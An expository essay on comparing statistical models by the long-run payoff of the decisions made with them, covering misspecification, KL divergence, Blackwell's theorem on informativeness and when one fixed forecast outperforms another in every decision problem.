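# Comparing statistical models by the payoff of the decisions they support

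## Judging a model by the decisions made with it

A statistical model is a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes, sometimes using observations about the case at hand. Examples include a formula that turns air pressure and humidity into a chance of rain, a hospital's table of survival rates by age, and the statement that a certain coin lands heads 45% of the time. People usually want models to help them make decisions, but statisticians mostly compare models by how well their probabilities fit data. The model that fits better sometimes leads to worse decisions.

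Another way to compare models is by the payoff of the decisions they lead to. Suppose someone always picks the action that looks best under a given model, while outcomes follow the true process. The person's average payoff over many such decisions is the model's score. The score makes sense even for a model that nobody believes, which is useful because hardly any model in use is exactly right and people normally have to choose between two wrong ones.

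### What goes into the score

The true distribution, p, is the one that generates outcomes, and the decision maker does not know it. A model q is misspecified when it differs from p, and a family of models is misspecified when none of its members equals p. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) treats misspecification as normal, since models are simplifications by design.

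A decision problem consists of a set of available actions and a payoff u(a, y) for each action a and outcome y. For example, a commuter must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a payoff of −1 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a payoff of 0 on a dry day and −4 on a wet one. A commuter who puts the chance of rain at q expects a payoff of −4q from leaving it at home, so carries it whenever q is above one quarter.

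Acting on a model means choosing in just this way: taking the action with the highest expected payoff according to the model, as if the model were true. Write a(q) for that action. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the practice as-if optimization; econometricians also know it as plug-in or two-step decision making. The long-run expected payoff of the model is then

V(q) = E_p[u(a(q), y)],

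where E_p is the average over outcomes y drawn from the true distribution.

The formula uses the model q to choose the action and the true distribution p to calculate that action's expected loss. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, but the commuter's model gives a 20% chance of rain. The commuter leaves the umbrella at home, expecting to lose 0.8 a day, but actually loses an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. With a rival model that gives a 40% chance, the commuter carries the umbrella and loses 1 a day, as would someone who knew the true probability. Both models are off by ten percentage points, but only the first leads to a worse decision, which adds 0.2 to the average daily loss.

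Economists who study mistaken beliefs score them in the same way. In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021), an agent chooses by her own, possibly distorted, beliefs, while an outside observer computes her welfare using the true probabilities.

The action a(p) has, by definition, the highest expected payoff under the true model p, so V(p) is at least as large as V(q) for every model q in every decision problem. A wrong model achieves the same payoff whenever it leads to the same action. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, a 2024 paper, proves the corresponding result for agents whose current choices affect the situations they face later. It shows that the correctly specified learner does at least as well as the misspecified one, and that the two do equally well if their policies coincide.

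V(q) can be estimated when the same decision is repeated, as it is for the commuter every working morning. If each day's weather is an independent draw from p, the law of large numbers implies that the average of the actual payoffs approaches V(q) over many mornings. Anyone can calculate that average from a diary of wet and dry days without knowing p, even though p appears in the definition of V(q). For a decision made only once, V(q) is still well defined, but it can't be estimated from a record of outcomes. The formula also assumes that the choice doesn't affect the outcome, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

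### A coin and two wrong models

*Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (Massari and Newton, 2020) gives an example in which the model that fits better leads to decisions with a much lower payoff. A coin lands heads with true probability 0.7. Alice considers only two models possible, one that gives heads probability 0.45 and one that gives it 0.9. Every period she guesses the next toss and earns a dollar if she is right.

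To say which model fits better, statisticians commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly a model's probabilities fit the true distribution:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] = E_p[log p(y)] − E_p[log q(y)].

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The model q enters only through the last term, its expected log likelihood, so the model with the lowest divergence is the one that gives the observed data the highest probability in the long run. For the coin, with natural logarithms:

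- the 0.45 model has divergence 0.7 log(0.7/0.45) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.55) ≈ 0.127;
- the 0.9 model has divergence 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154.

The 0.45 model fits better because the 0.9 model gives tails a probability of only 0.1, though tails comes up in three tosses out of ten. The logarithm penalizes such small probabilities heavily. The 0.45 model gives a run of 100 tosses with 70 heads a probability about 14 times as high as the 0.9 model does. This advantage tends to compound with further tosses, so a Bayesian learner who starts with some belief in each model ends up certain of the 0.45 one.

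Alice's model gives heads a probability of 0.45, so she guesses tails and is right 30% of the time. With the 0.9 model, she would have guessed heads and been right 70% of the time. Someone who knew the true probability would also guess heads and earn no more. Over 100 tosses, guessing heads would earn about 40 dollars more than guessing tails, give or take about nine, so even a short record would show the difference.

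*How to Pick a Model if You Must* (2026) distinguishes two conditions on a person whose models may all be wrong. The choice condition requires every action the person uses to maximize expected payoff under the person's beliefs. The fitting condition requires every model the person takes seriously to maximize expected log likelihood. Alice meets both, because she has the best-fitting model on her list and chooses the best action under it. She still loses 70% of her guesses, because neither condition depends on the payoff she actually earns.

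Measuring fit by squared distance from the truth instead of KL divergence favours the 0.9 model, which is off by 0.2, over the 0.45 model, which is off by 0.25. The 0.9 model is the right choice for this bet, but not for every bet on the same coin.

### Changing the price

Suppose a ticket costs t dollars and pays one dollar if a coin lands heads. Deciding whether to buy it is a threshold problem, a choice between acting and not acting on a yes-or-no outcome, where acting is profitable on average only if the outcome's probability exceeds the cost t. Someone who relies on a model that gives heads a probability of q buys the ticket when q is above t. If the true probability of heads is 0.7, buying earns 0.7 − t dollars on average and declining earns nothing. The model therefore affects the payoff only through whether q is above t.

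Alice's guessing game is the case t = 0.5 with the stakes doubled. Guessing heads instead of tails gains a dollar on heads and loses one on tails, which is exactly what two tickets at 50 cents would do. Other prices give other verdicts:

| Price of the ticket | Acting on the 0.45 model | Acting on the 0.9 model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | buys, gains $0.40 | buys, gains $0.40 | equal |
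| $0.60 | declines, $0 | buys, gains $0.10 | 0.9 |
| $0.80 | declines, $0 | buys, loses $0.10 | 0.45 |
| $0.95 | declines, $0 | declines, $0 | equal |

At prices between 0.45 and 0.7, the 0.9 model does better because the ticket is worth buying and only that model's user buys it. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the 0.45 model does better because the ticket is a bad bet and only that model's user declines it. Below 0.45 both users buy, and above 0.9 neither does, so the models do equally well. A bettor therefore can't pick the better model at every price from a single score for each, whether that score is KL divergence, squared distance or anything else.

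The same thing happens wherever people act on probabilities at different cut-offs. In medical classification, the cut-off is the probability at which a doctor intervenes, and it varies with the harm of the treatment and of the disease. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) concludes that if no source of probability judgements is better for all payoffs, there is no ranking independent of context, and different decision problems may favour different systems. The paper presents this as the correct answer rather than a gap in the method. That seems right, because we can't say which of the two coin models is better without knowing the price.

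### Outperforming in every decision problem

Some pairs of models can be ranked without knowing the price. For example, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 does at least as well as the 0.9 model at every price, although it is also wrong. Their users decide differently only at prices between 0.8 and 0.9, where buying loses money and only the 0.9 user buys.

The definition asks for this kind of superiority across decision problems of every sort, including those with many actions and elaborate payoffs. Model A *outperforms* model B if acting on A gives at least as high a long-run expected payoff as acting on B in every decision problem:

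V(A) ≥ V(B) for every set of actions and every payoff function u.

The true distribution p and the two models stay fixed, and only the decision problem varies. Frick and colleagues use the same test for biases in learning. They consider one bias more harmful than another if it gives people a lower expected payoff under the true probabilities in every decision problem.

The stricter test is too demanding for a person with one known decision to make. That person needs only V for that decision, and should use the 0.9 model at a price of 0.60 even though it does not outperform the 0.45 model. The stricter test suits someone who must recommend a model without knowing what others will do with it, such as the publisher of a forecast that farmers, airlines and insurers will all read. It also guards against reading too much into a single problem. In the guessing game, for example, a model that gives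 heads a probability of 0.51 has the same payoff as one that gives 0.99, since both lead to the same guess.

The definition requires a payoff "at least as high", not strictly higher, because some decision problems contain an action that is best whatever happens. In these problems, which Frick and colleagues call trivial, every model leads to the same payoff. If the definition required a strictly higher payoff in every problem, no model could outperform any other.

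Outperformance is a partial order, meaning that it ranks models consistently but leaves some pairs unranked, such as the coin's 0.45 and 0.9 models. If A outperforms B and B outperforms C, then A outperforms C. Two different fixed forecasts cannot each outperform the other. For a coin, if the price is strictly between the two forecasts and does not equal p, the user of one forecast buys and the user of the other declines, so their average payoffs differ. Models whose probabilities vary from case to case, however, can tie in every problem without being identical, for instance by making the same errors about different but equally common groups of cases.

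How many pairs of models go unranked depends on the setting. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2016) studies decision makers who fit a causal diagram, possibly a mistaken one, to the long-run distribution of several variables. Frick and colleagues report that in this setting no two diagrams can be robustly ranked by payoff unless one of them is fully connected and hence correctly specified. In their own setting, with two possible states and many observations, almost any two biases that lead to the same eventual beliefs can be ranked.

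Even when the order ranks two models, it doesn't show how much better one is than the other. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) makes the same criticism of the classical ranking of information sources, which is also partial and purely ordinal. Measuring a gap across all problems requires some limit on the stakes, because doubling every payoff doubles the gap. The paper therefore considers only problems in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes.

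When two actions are equally good under a model, a(q) could be either one, and V(q) is undefined until some rule picks between them. Suppose two people both believe the coin is fair and play Alice's game. One guesses heads and earns 0.7, and the other guesses tails and earns 0.3, so their payoffs differ even though they use the same model. Frick and colleagues avoid this by fixing an order over the actions in each decision problem and having both agents choose the highest-ranked of their tied actions. The definition of outperformance here follows that convention. Massari and Newton instead treat each pairing of a model with one of its best actions as a separate object, which suits their question of what a player should learn to do.

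### Wald, Box and Manski

Scoring a procedure by its average consequences goes back to Abraham Wald, who began to develop statistical decision theory in a 1939 paper and completed it in a 1950 treatise. Wald studied statistical decision functions, which are rules that map each possible data set to an action. He judged a rule by its expected welfare across repeated samples, calculated separately for each possible state of the world.

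Manski contrasts Wald's approach with the hypothesis tests of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which cap the probability of one type of error, usually at 5%, regardless of how much harm the error would do. In Wald's approach, the expected loss from a choice between two actions is the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by the difference in welfare. A 5% chance of picking the inferior treatment lowers expected survival by 0.05 percentage points if the treatments' survival rates differ by one point, and by 1.5 points if they differ by thirty.

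Wald's theory included little about wrong models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues observe that people who pose decision problems in Wald's manner often assume that the correct model is among those the decision maker has listed. They compare that model to the phoenix in a libretto by Metastasio, which everyone says exists though nobody knows where it is.

The slogan "All models are wrong, but some are useful" comes from the statistician George Box. Rick Wicklin's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (SAS, 2025) traces the first half to a 1976 article by Box. The full sentence appeared in his 1978 conference paper and later in a 1987 textbook he wrote with Norman Draper. In the 1976 article, Box urged scientists to look for what is "importantly wrong" and not to worry about mice when there are tigers about.

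The statistician David Cox thought it unhelpful just to call all models wrong, since the word "model" already implies simplification. Box's distinction between mice (unimportant errors) and tigers (important ones) is more useful than the slogan, and long-run expected payoff gives it a definite meaning. An error matters when it changes the action for the worse. The 0.9 model overstates the chance of heads by 0.2, which doesn't change the decision when the ticket costs 50 cents but leads to a bad purchase when it costs 80.

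Manski joined the two strands. In his account, a planner who uses a model replaces the full list of states considered possible (the state space) with a simpler list (the model space) and acts as though the simpler list were complete. Econometricians had typically justified decision rules based on models by showing that they work well if the model is correct. Manski proposes evaluating these rules by the welfare they yield across the whole state space, including states that the model leaves out. He writes, "Usefulness depends on the decision context," and considers a model useful if decisions based on it do acceptably well compared with what is possible. He calls the idea obvious in retrospect but not widely appreciated.

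Manski fixes the decision problem and considers every state of the world that the planner thinks possible, since the planner does not know which one is true, whereas outperformance is defined for a fixed truth and across every decision problem anyone might face. In 1951, David Blackwell ranked sources of information across all decision problems, for users who interpret every signal correctly. Frick and colleagues describe their ranking for a single observation as the counterpart of Blackwell's, which fixes the source of information and varies how the user misreads it.

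## Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information

Blackwell's theorem compares two sources of information, such as two medical tests or two weather services. It shows that one source is at least as valuable as the other in every decision problem exactly when someone who has the first could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first's results.

### Experiments and their value

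Blackwell called a source of information an experiment. An experiment is a table with a row for each state of the world and a column for each signal, and each cell holds the probability of that signal in that state. The state is whatever the payoff depends on, which the umbrella and coin examples called the outcome. For instance, a weather service might announce "wet" or "fine" every evening and be right 80% of the time, whatever the next day brings:

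| Next day | "wet" | "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dry | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, a commuter who hears "wet" gives rain a probability of 0.8, and one who hears "fine" gives it 0.2. As before, the commuter loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet, and so carries it whenever the chance of rain is above one quarter. Without a signal, the commuter carries it every day and loses 1 a day. With the service, the commuter leaves it at home after "fine", for an average loss of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 on those days and 0.9 a day overall, so the service is worth 0.1 a day. A service that was right 70% of the time would be worth nothing to this commuter, because the chance of rain after "fine" would still be 0.3 and the commuter would carry the umbrella anyway.

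In general, write X(x|s) for the probability that experiment X gives signal x in state s, and π(s) for the probability of state s before any signal, called the prior. Someone who picks the best action after each signal has the expected payoff

W(X) = Σ_x max_a Σ_s π(s) X(x|s) u(a, s).

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls X *more informative* than Y if, in every decision problem, users of X can achieve every combination of expected losses across states that users of Y can. This definition involves no prior. Renou and Venel (2023), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, note that it is equivalent to requiring W(X) ≥ W(Y) in every decision problem, under any prior that gives every state a positive probability. The choice of prior makes no difference because π(s) and u(a, s) enter the formula for W only as a product. Changing the prior has the same effect as rescaling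 the payoffs in each state, and the definition already covers all payoffs.

### Three equivalent conditions

When there are finitely many states and signals, Blackwell's theorem states that these conditions are equivalent:

1. X is more informative than Y, so W(X) ≥ W(Y) in every decision problem.
2. Y is a garbling of X. There are probabilities G(y|x), the same in every state, such that Y(y|s) = Σ_x G(y|x) X(x|s).
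3. X spreads out its users' beliefs more than Y does, in the sense of the *convex order*. For every continuous convex function c, the average of c(r) is at least as high under X as under Y, where r is the user's belief after seeing the signal (the posterior).

Someone garbles a signal x by drawing a new signal y with probability G(y|x) and passing on only y. They need to know x but not the state.

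A die roll can turn the 80% weather service into a 70% one. Someone listens to the announcement, reverses it if the die shows a six, and otherwise repeats it. The new announcement is right if the original was right and the die doesn't show a six, or if the original was wrong and the die shows a six. This has probability 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. By the theorem, the 80% service is therefore at least as good as the 70% one for every user. Adding noise can't turn the 70% service into the 80% one, because the only matrix G that would turn the 70% table into the 80% one contains the entries 1.25 and −0.25, which aren't probabilities.

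Blackwell credited the idea of comparing experiments by what their users can achieve to H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman. In 1951 he proved that a garbling is never more valuable than the original, but he proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that also works without that restriction.

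### Why the first two conditions are equivalent

The easy half of the proof is that garbling never raises the payoff. Suppose Y is a garbling of X, and take any decision problem and any rule for choosing actions from Y's signals. Someone who has only X can observe x, draw a y with probabilities G(y|x), and take the action the rule prescribes for y. In every state, they take each action with the same probability as someone who has Y, so they earn the same expected payoff. The best use of X is therefore at least as good as the best use of Y. The random draw only shows what X's user could achieve. They can do as well without it, because an average of several actions' expected payoffs never exceeds the highest of them.

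The harder half is that a source which is better in every problem must be able to imitate the other. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short argument, adapted from Henrique de Oliveira, that works by contradiction. Suppose that Y is not a garbling of X, and consider the set of all tables that someone could produce by garbling X with Y's signals as the possible results. This set is closed and bounded. It is also convex, since tossing a coin to decide between two garblings is itself a garbling. Y lies outside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are numbers v(y, s) such that

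Σ v(y, s) Y(y|s) > Σ v(y, s) Z(y|s) for every table Z in the set,

where both sums run over all signals y and states s.

These numbers define a decision problem in which Y beats X. Each action is to announce one of Y's signals, and announcing y in state s gives a payoff of v(y, s). All states are equally likely. A person who observes Y and announces the signal has an expected payoff equal to the left-hand side divided by the number of states. A person who observes X must choose a rule, possibly random, for turning X's signals into announcements. Any such rule is a garbling of X, so its expected payoff is only the right-hand side for some Z, divided by the same number. X is therefore not more informative than Y.

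*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) replaces the hyperplane argument with a zero-sum game. One player chooses a decision rule for Y's signals, and the other chooses how to garble X. If X is more informative than Y, the second player can match any given rule with some garbling, though perhaps a different one for each rule. In equilibrium, the second player has a single garbling that matches every rule, and that garbling must reproduce Y exactly. By the theorem, checking a single table G therefore replaces comparing X and Y in every decision problem.

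### More informative signals spread out beliefs

The third condition holds because noise averages beliefs. When the garbled weather service announces "wet", the original announcement was "wet" with probability 5/6 and "fine" with probability 1/6. The user's belief is the average of the original beliefs with these weights, 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7. The garbled service produces beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for the original, and both pairs average to the prior of 0.5.

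A garbling always averages beliefs in this way. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as high as the function of the average, so the second condition implies the third.

The third condition implies the first. The best expected payoff for someone with belief r is the maximum over actions of Σ_s r(s) u(a, s). Each action's expected payoff is linear in r, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. So if X's beliefs are more spread out in the convex order, the average best payoff is at least as high under X, for any payoff function u.

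With two states, tickets are enough to check the convex order. If the ticket from the coin example pays on rain instead of heads, someone who gives rain a probability of r expects to gain max(r − t, 0) at a price of t. Averaging over the signals gives the following gains, in dollars:

| Price of the ticket | No signal | Right 70% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
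| $0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| $0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| $0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| $0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blackwell's 1951 paper proves that, with two states, one experiment is more informative than another exactly when it does at least as well at every price in a test equivalent to this one. This is because a straight line plus a positive combination of these ticket payoffs can approximate any convex function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as desired. The straight line doesn't affect the comparison because both experiments' beliefs have the same average.

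The gains also measure how far apart the sources are. The 80% service's largest lead over the 70% one is 5 cents, at prices between 30 and 70 cents. According to *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, twice the largest lead is the most that one source can gain over the other in any problem within that paper's limit on stakes. Here that maximum is 10 cents. A person who earns a dollar for guessing the weather correctly gains this much by being right 80% of the time instead of 70%.

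Pruss (2025) reaches the same order without mentioning practical decisions. He scores beliefs with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Each such rule corresponds to a convex function of the belief, so an experiment that does at least as well as another under every rule satisfies the third condition.

### Experiments that the theorem leaves unranked

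Many pairs of experiments satisfy none of the conditions in either direction. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example with two equally likely states. In weather terms, one instrument shows a green light before half of all dry days and never before a wet one. Another shows a red light before half of all wet days and never before a dry one. Otherwise, each instrument stays dark.

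The green light helps the commuter because it rules out rain on a quarter of all days. The commuter can leave the umbrella at home on those days, which cuts the average loss from 1 to 0.75. The red light doesn't help, because even when it is off, the chance of rain is one third, high enough to make the umbrella worth taking.

A farmer who can spend $60 on covering a crop to prevent $100 of rain damage gains on average by covering it when the chance of rain is above 60%. With the green light, the farmer covers the crop on all days when the light stays off, when the chance of rain is two thirds, and gains $5 a day on average. With the red light, the farmer covers it only when rain is certain and gains $10 a day on average. The two instruments have the same mutual information, a standard measure of how much a signal reduces uncertainty, so neither person can use that measure to choose which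 one to buy.

When there are two states and two signals, Blackwell's theorem implies that one experiment is more informative than another exactly when the interval between its two possible beliefs contains the interval between the other's. The 80% service is more informative than the 70% one because the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 contains the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. The green light's beliefs are 0 and 2/3, and the red light's are 1/3 and 1. Neither interval contains the other, so neither light is more informative than the other.

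With three or more states, small changes in probabilities can more easily break a ranking. Blackwell considers a signal that has probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states, say low, medium and high demand for a product. It is more informative than another two-signal experiment if and only if the other signal's probability in the middle state is halfway between its probabilities in the outer two. It is therefore more informative than a signal with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but not one with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.61.

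The weaker signal is more useful than the strong experiment when the decision is whether to take an action that pays 1 if demand is low or high and −2 if it is medium, with all three equally likely. After either result of the strong experiment, the action's expected payoff is exactly zero. When the weaker signal appears, the action is barely worth taking, for an average gain of 0.01/3 per decision. A ranking that covers every decision problem has to account for even this tiny gain, since someone could face this problem with stakes of millions.

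An instrument with a smaller measurement error isn't always more informative. If two instruments measure a quantity with normally distributed errors centred on zero, the one with the smaller variance is more informative, because adding independent normal noise to its reading gives the same distribution as the other's reading. Renou and Venel recall an example by Erich Lehmann in which the errors are uniform instead, within 1/3 of the true value for one instrument and within 1/2 for the other. In that example, neither instrument is more informative than the other.

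A partial ranking can still identify the best option. Blackwell applied his to a survey in which a researcher knows how common two traits are in a population and wants to know whether they are independent or overlap to some other specific degree. For each observation, the researcher can pick a person from those with the first trait, those without it, those with the second or those without it, and then check for the other trait. If 10% of people have the first trait and 30% have the second, these groups make up 10%, 90%, 30% and 70% of the population. Sampling only from the smallest group is more informative than any other way of choosing the same number of people, whatever decision the results will inform. Sampling from the largest group is the least informative, and the other two options cannot be ranked against each other.

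These rankings apply to choosing between sources, not to the value of adding one source to another. Suppose the 70% weather service works independently of the 80% one. The 70% service is worthless to the commuter on its own but useful alongside the 80% one. When the better service announces "fine" and the other "wet", the chance of rain is 0.37, so the commuter now takes the umbrella. The average loss falls from 0.9 with the 80% service alone to 0.81 with both. Under the theorem, a user could garble the better signal to imitate the worse one, but the worse one need not have been produced that way, so it can add information.

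Weaker orders rank more pairs of sources. *Weighted Garbling* (2024), for example, loosens the garbling condition. But Blackwell's order has equivalent descriptions in terms of payoffs and of added information, and *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that no strictly weaker order has this property for users who follow Bayes' rule.

### What the user has to know

Blackwell's theorem assumes a user who knows the true table of signal probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule. For such a user, a weather service that is right only 20% of the time is exactly as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, since the user can reverse its announcements. A commuter who took the less accurate service's announcements at face value would lose 2.1 a day, more than twice as much as with no service. More information can also hurt a user who updates incorrectly. Whitmeyer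 (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers rules that systematically distort Bayesian beliefs, and proves that only Bayes' rule ensures both that more information never lowers the payoff and that it always raises it in some decision problem.

The formula for W(X) assumes that the table X used to choose an action also determines that action's payoff. The payoff V(q) of a wrong model instead uses q to choose the action and the true distribution p to evaluate it. Blackwell's theorem ranks sources of information only when these two distributions are the same, so it does not rank wrong models.

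## When one fixed forecast beats another in every decision

Wrong models need a condition of their own. It is easiest to find for fixed forecasts, which give the same probabilities on every occasion. Consider a football match that ends in a home win, a draw or an away win with true probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The forecast r = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) overrates the visitors. Another forecast q outperforms r if and only if

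q = αp + (1−α)r for some α between 0 and 1,

which means that q lies on the straight line from r to the truth. Put differently, q must remove the same fraction α of the error from each of r's probabilities.

The forecast (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) does this with α = 1/2. It halves r's errors on the home win and the away win and keeps r's probability for the draw, which is already correct. Its users therefore do at least as well as r's users in every decision about the match, even though it is still off by 15 percentage points on both the home win and the away win.

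### Forecasts on the line

Sufficiency takes only a comparison of two actions. In any decision problem, let a be the action that q's user chooses and b the action that r's user chooses. Write d(y) = u(a, y) − u(b, y) for the amount by which a pays more than b when the outcome is y. Action a is best under q, so E_q[d] ≥ 0. Action b is best under r, so E_r[d] ≤ 0. If q = αp + (1−α)r, the expectations mix in the same way:

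E_q[d] = αE_p[d] + (1−α)E_r[d].

For α above 0, this rearranges to

E_p[d] = (E_q[d] − (1−α)E_r[d]) / α ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is V(q) − V(r), the difference between the two users' long-run expected payoffs, so q's user does at least as well. If α = 0, the two forecasts are identical, and the convention for breaking ties makes both users choose the same action. The proof uses this convention only in that case.

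For example, suppose a ticket costs 30 cents and pays a dollar on a home win. Someone who relies on the midpoint forecast expects to gain 5 cents and buys. Someone who relies on r expects to lose 10 cents and declines. The formula gives a true expected gain of (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10)/0.5 = 0.20, or 20 cents, which agrees with the direct calculation, 0.5 − 0.3, and is four times the buyer's estimate. In general, the true advantage of a over b is at least E_q[d]/α, so people who switch from r to a forecast on the line never overestimate the gain from switching.

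### Forecasts off the line

If q is not on the line from r to p, some bet exists that q's user takes and should refuse. A bet is a list of payoffs d(y), one for each outcome, and declining it pays nothing. The bet has to satisfy three inequalities:

E_q[d] > 0, E_r[d] < 0 and E_p[d] < 0.

Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result on linear inequalities, determines when such a bet exists. For any finite list of vectors, either some vector d has a positive inner product with all of them, or some non-negative weights, not all zero, make their weighted sum zero, but never both.

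Apply this to the vectors q, −r and −p. If no suitable bet exists, there are non-negative weights λ, μ and ν, not all zero, such that λq = μr + νp. Each forecast's probabilities add up to 1, so adding up the components gives λ = μ + ν. The weight λ can't be zero, since μ and ν would then be zero as well. Dividing by it gives

q = (μ/λ)r + (ν/λ)p,

which is a point on the line with α = ν/λ. So whenever q is off the line, the bet exists. The user of q accepts it and loses on average, while the user of r declines and loses nothing.

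This half of the proof uses only decisions about whether to take a bet. So if one forecast does at least as well as another in all such decisions, it does at least as well in every decision problem, however many actions the problem has.

### Fitting better without outperforming

The forecast (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) is much closer to the match's true probabilities than the midpoint is. Its largest error is 5 percentage points, and its KL divergence is about a tenth of the midpoint's.

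| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | KL divergence | Outperforms r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.275 | – |
| Midpoint | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.066 | yes |
| Close forecast | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.006 | no |

Suppose a bet pays $5 on a draw, costs $8 on an away win and pays nothing on a home win. Under the close forecast its expected payoff is 5 × 0.35 − 8 × 0.20 = +$0.15, so someone who relies on that forecast accepts. The true expected payoff is 5 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.2 = −$0.10. Someone who relies on r expects to lose $2.50 and declines. Although r greatly overstates the chance of an away win, the person who declines ends up 10 cents better off on average than the person who accepts.

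The close forecast is off the line because it gives a draw a probability of 0.35. The forecast r gives a draw the correct probability, 0.3, so every point on the line does too.

A forecast must have a lower KL divergence than another to outperform it, but a lower divergence is not sufficient. KL divergence is a convex function of the forecast and is zero at the truth, so a forecast on the line between r and the truth has a divergence of at most (1−α) times r's. The midpoint's divergence is 0.066, well below half of r's 0.275.

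The same problem arises in machine learning with digital twins, which are simulators fitted to data from a real system such as a patient. Amad and van der Schaar (2026) prove in *DT²* that if no model in a family matches the real system, the best-fitting one ranks some set of policies wrongly for some payoff function. This is true of any wrong model, not only the best-fitting one. If a model gets the probability of an event wrong, its users make the wrong choice about a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and is priced between the model's probability and the true one.

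Under the second theorem, which is more informative, another model in the family that is closer to the truth about such an event ranks the policies strictly better. In the paper's example, two simulators rank diabetes treatment plans by how long each plan keeps glucose in the right range. The simulator with the smaller average error ranks the plans in the wrong order, and the other ranks them correctly. In a set of control tasks, training simulators partly to rank policies correctly cut the payoff lost through bad choices by more than half but raised the average squared error by 17%.

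### How much a forecast near the line can lose

A forecast that narrowly misses the line loses little. Suppose q differs from some point αp + (1−α)r by at most ε in the probability of any event, with α above 0. Repeating the sufficiency argument with this discrepancy included gives

E_p[d] ≥ −(ε/α) × (largest value of d − smallest value of d).

The close forecast is within 0.05 of the truth, which is the point with α = 1, so its users earn at most 5 cents less on average than r's users for each dollar by which d varies across outcomes. A ticket that costs 34 cents and pays a dollar on a draw comes near this limit. The close forecast's user buys it and loses 4 cents on average, while r's user declines it.

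The gap can be much larger the other way. When a home-win ticket costs 21 cents, the close forecast's user buys it and gains 29 cents on average, while r's user declines again. Someone choosing between the two forecasts without knowing which decisions lie ahead could reasonably take the close one, even though it does not outperform r in every decision.

### Correcting only some of the errors

The condition requires every error to shrink by the same fraction, so a correction that changes them unequally can make some decisions worse. Suppose another match has true probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and a forecast r = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The forecaster learns that the home team's true chance is 0.4 and rescales the other two probabilities in proportion, which gives (0.4, 0.15, 0.45). The KL divergence falls from 0.335 to 0.230, but the rescaling lowers the forecast chance of a draw, which was already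 too low. Users of the old forecast buy draw tickets at 18 cents and gain 22 cents on average, while users of the new one decline them.

Moving every probability towards the truth does not guarantee that a forecast beats r in every decision either. The forecast (0.25, 0.35, 0.4) is closer to the truth than r on all three outcomes, but it removes unequal shares of r's error, a quarter on the home win, three quarters on the draw and half on the away win. Its users still do at least as well as r's users at every price in a threshold problem about any single event, because its probability for the event lies between r's and the true one.

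Users of the new forecast can still lose money on a bet that pays on one outcome and loses on another. Suppose the bet pays a dollar on a draw, costs a dollar on a home win and carries a 5-cent fee whatever happens. The new forecast makes a draw 10 percentage points more likely than a home win, so its user expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. In truth the two results are equally likely, and the user loses 5 cents on average. They are also equally likely under r, so r's user declines.

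This can't happen with two outcomes. The errors in their probabilities are equal and opposite, so any correction removes the same fraction of both. Tickets at every price are therefore enough to compare two forecasts.

### How often a ranking exists

The same equation, solved for p, gives the truths at which q outperforms r:

p = r + (q − r)/α, for α above 0 and up to 1.

These are the points reached by starting at r, going to q and continuing in the same direction until some probability reaches zero. They include q itself, at α = 1.

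With two outcomes, if q gives heads a higher probability than r does, q outperforms r whenever the true probability of heads is at or above q's, and r outperforms q whenever it is at or below r's. The forecasts can't be ranked when the true probability is strictly between theirs, as with the coin forecasts of 0.45 and 0.9 at a true probability of 0.7. If every true probability were equally likely, the probability that two forecasts can't be ranked would equal the distance between them.

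With three outcomes, the possible distributions fill a triangle, and the true distributions under which q outperforms r form a line segment inside it. The midpoint forecast (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) outperforms r only if the true chance of a draw is exactly 0.3 and that of a home win is between 0.35 and 0.7. A line segment has no area, so if the truth came from any continuous distribution over the triangle, the probability that either of two given forecasts outperforms the other would be zero. The same holds with more outcomes, because the true distributions that allow a ranking still form a line while the space gains dimensions.

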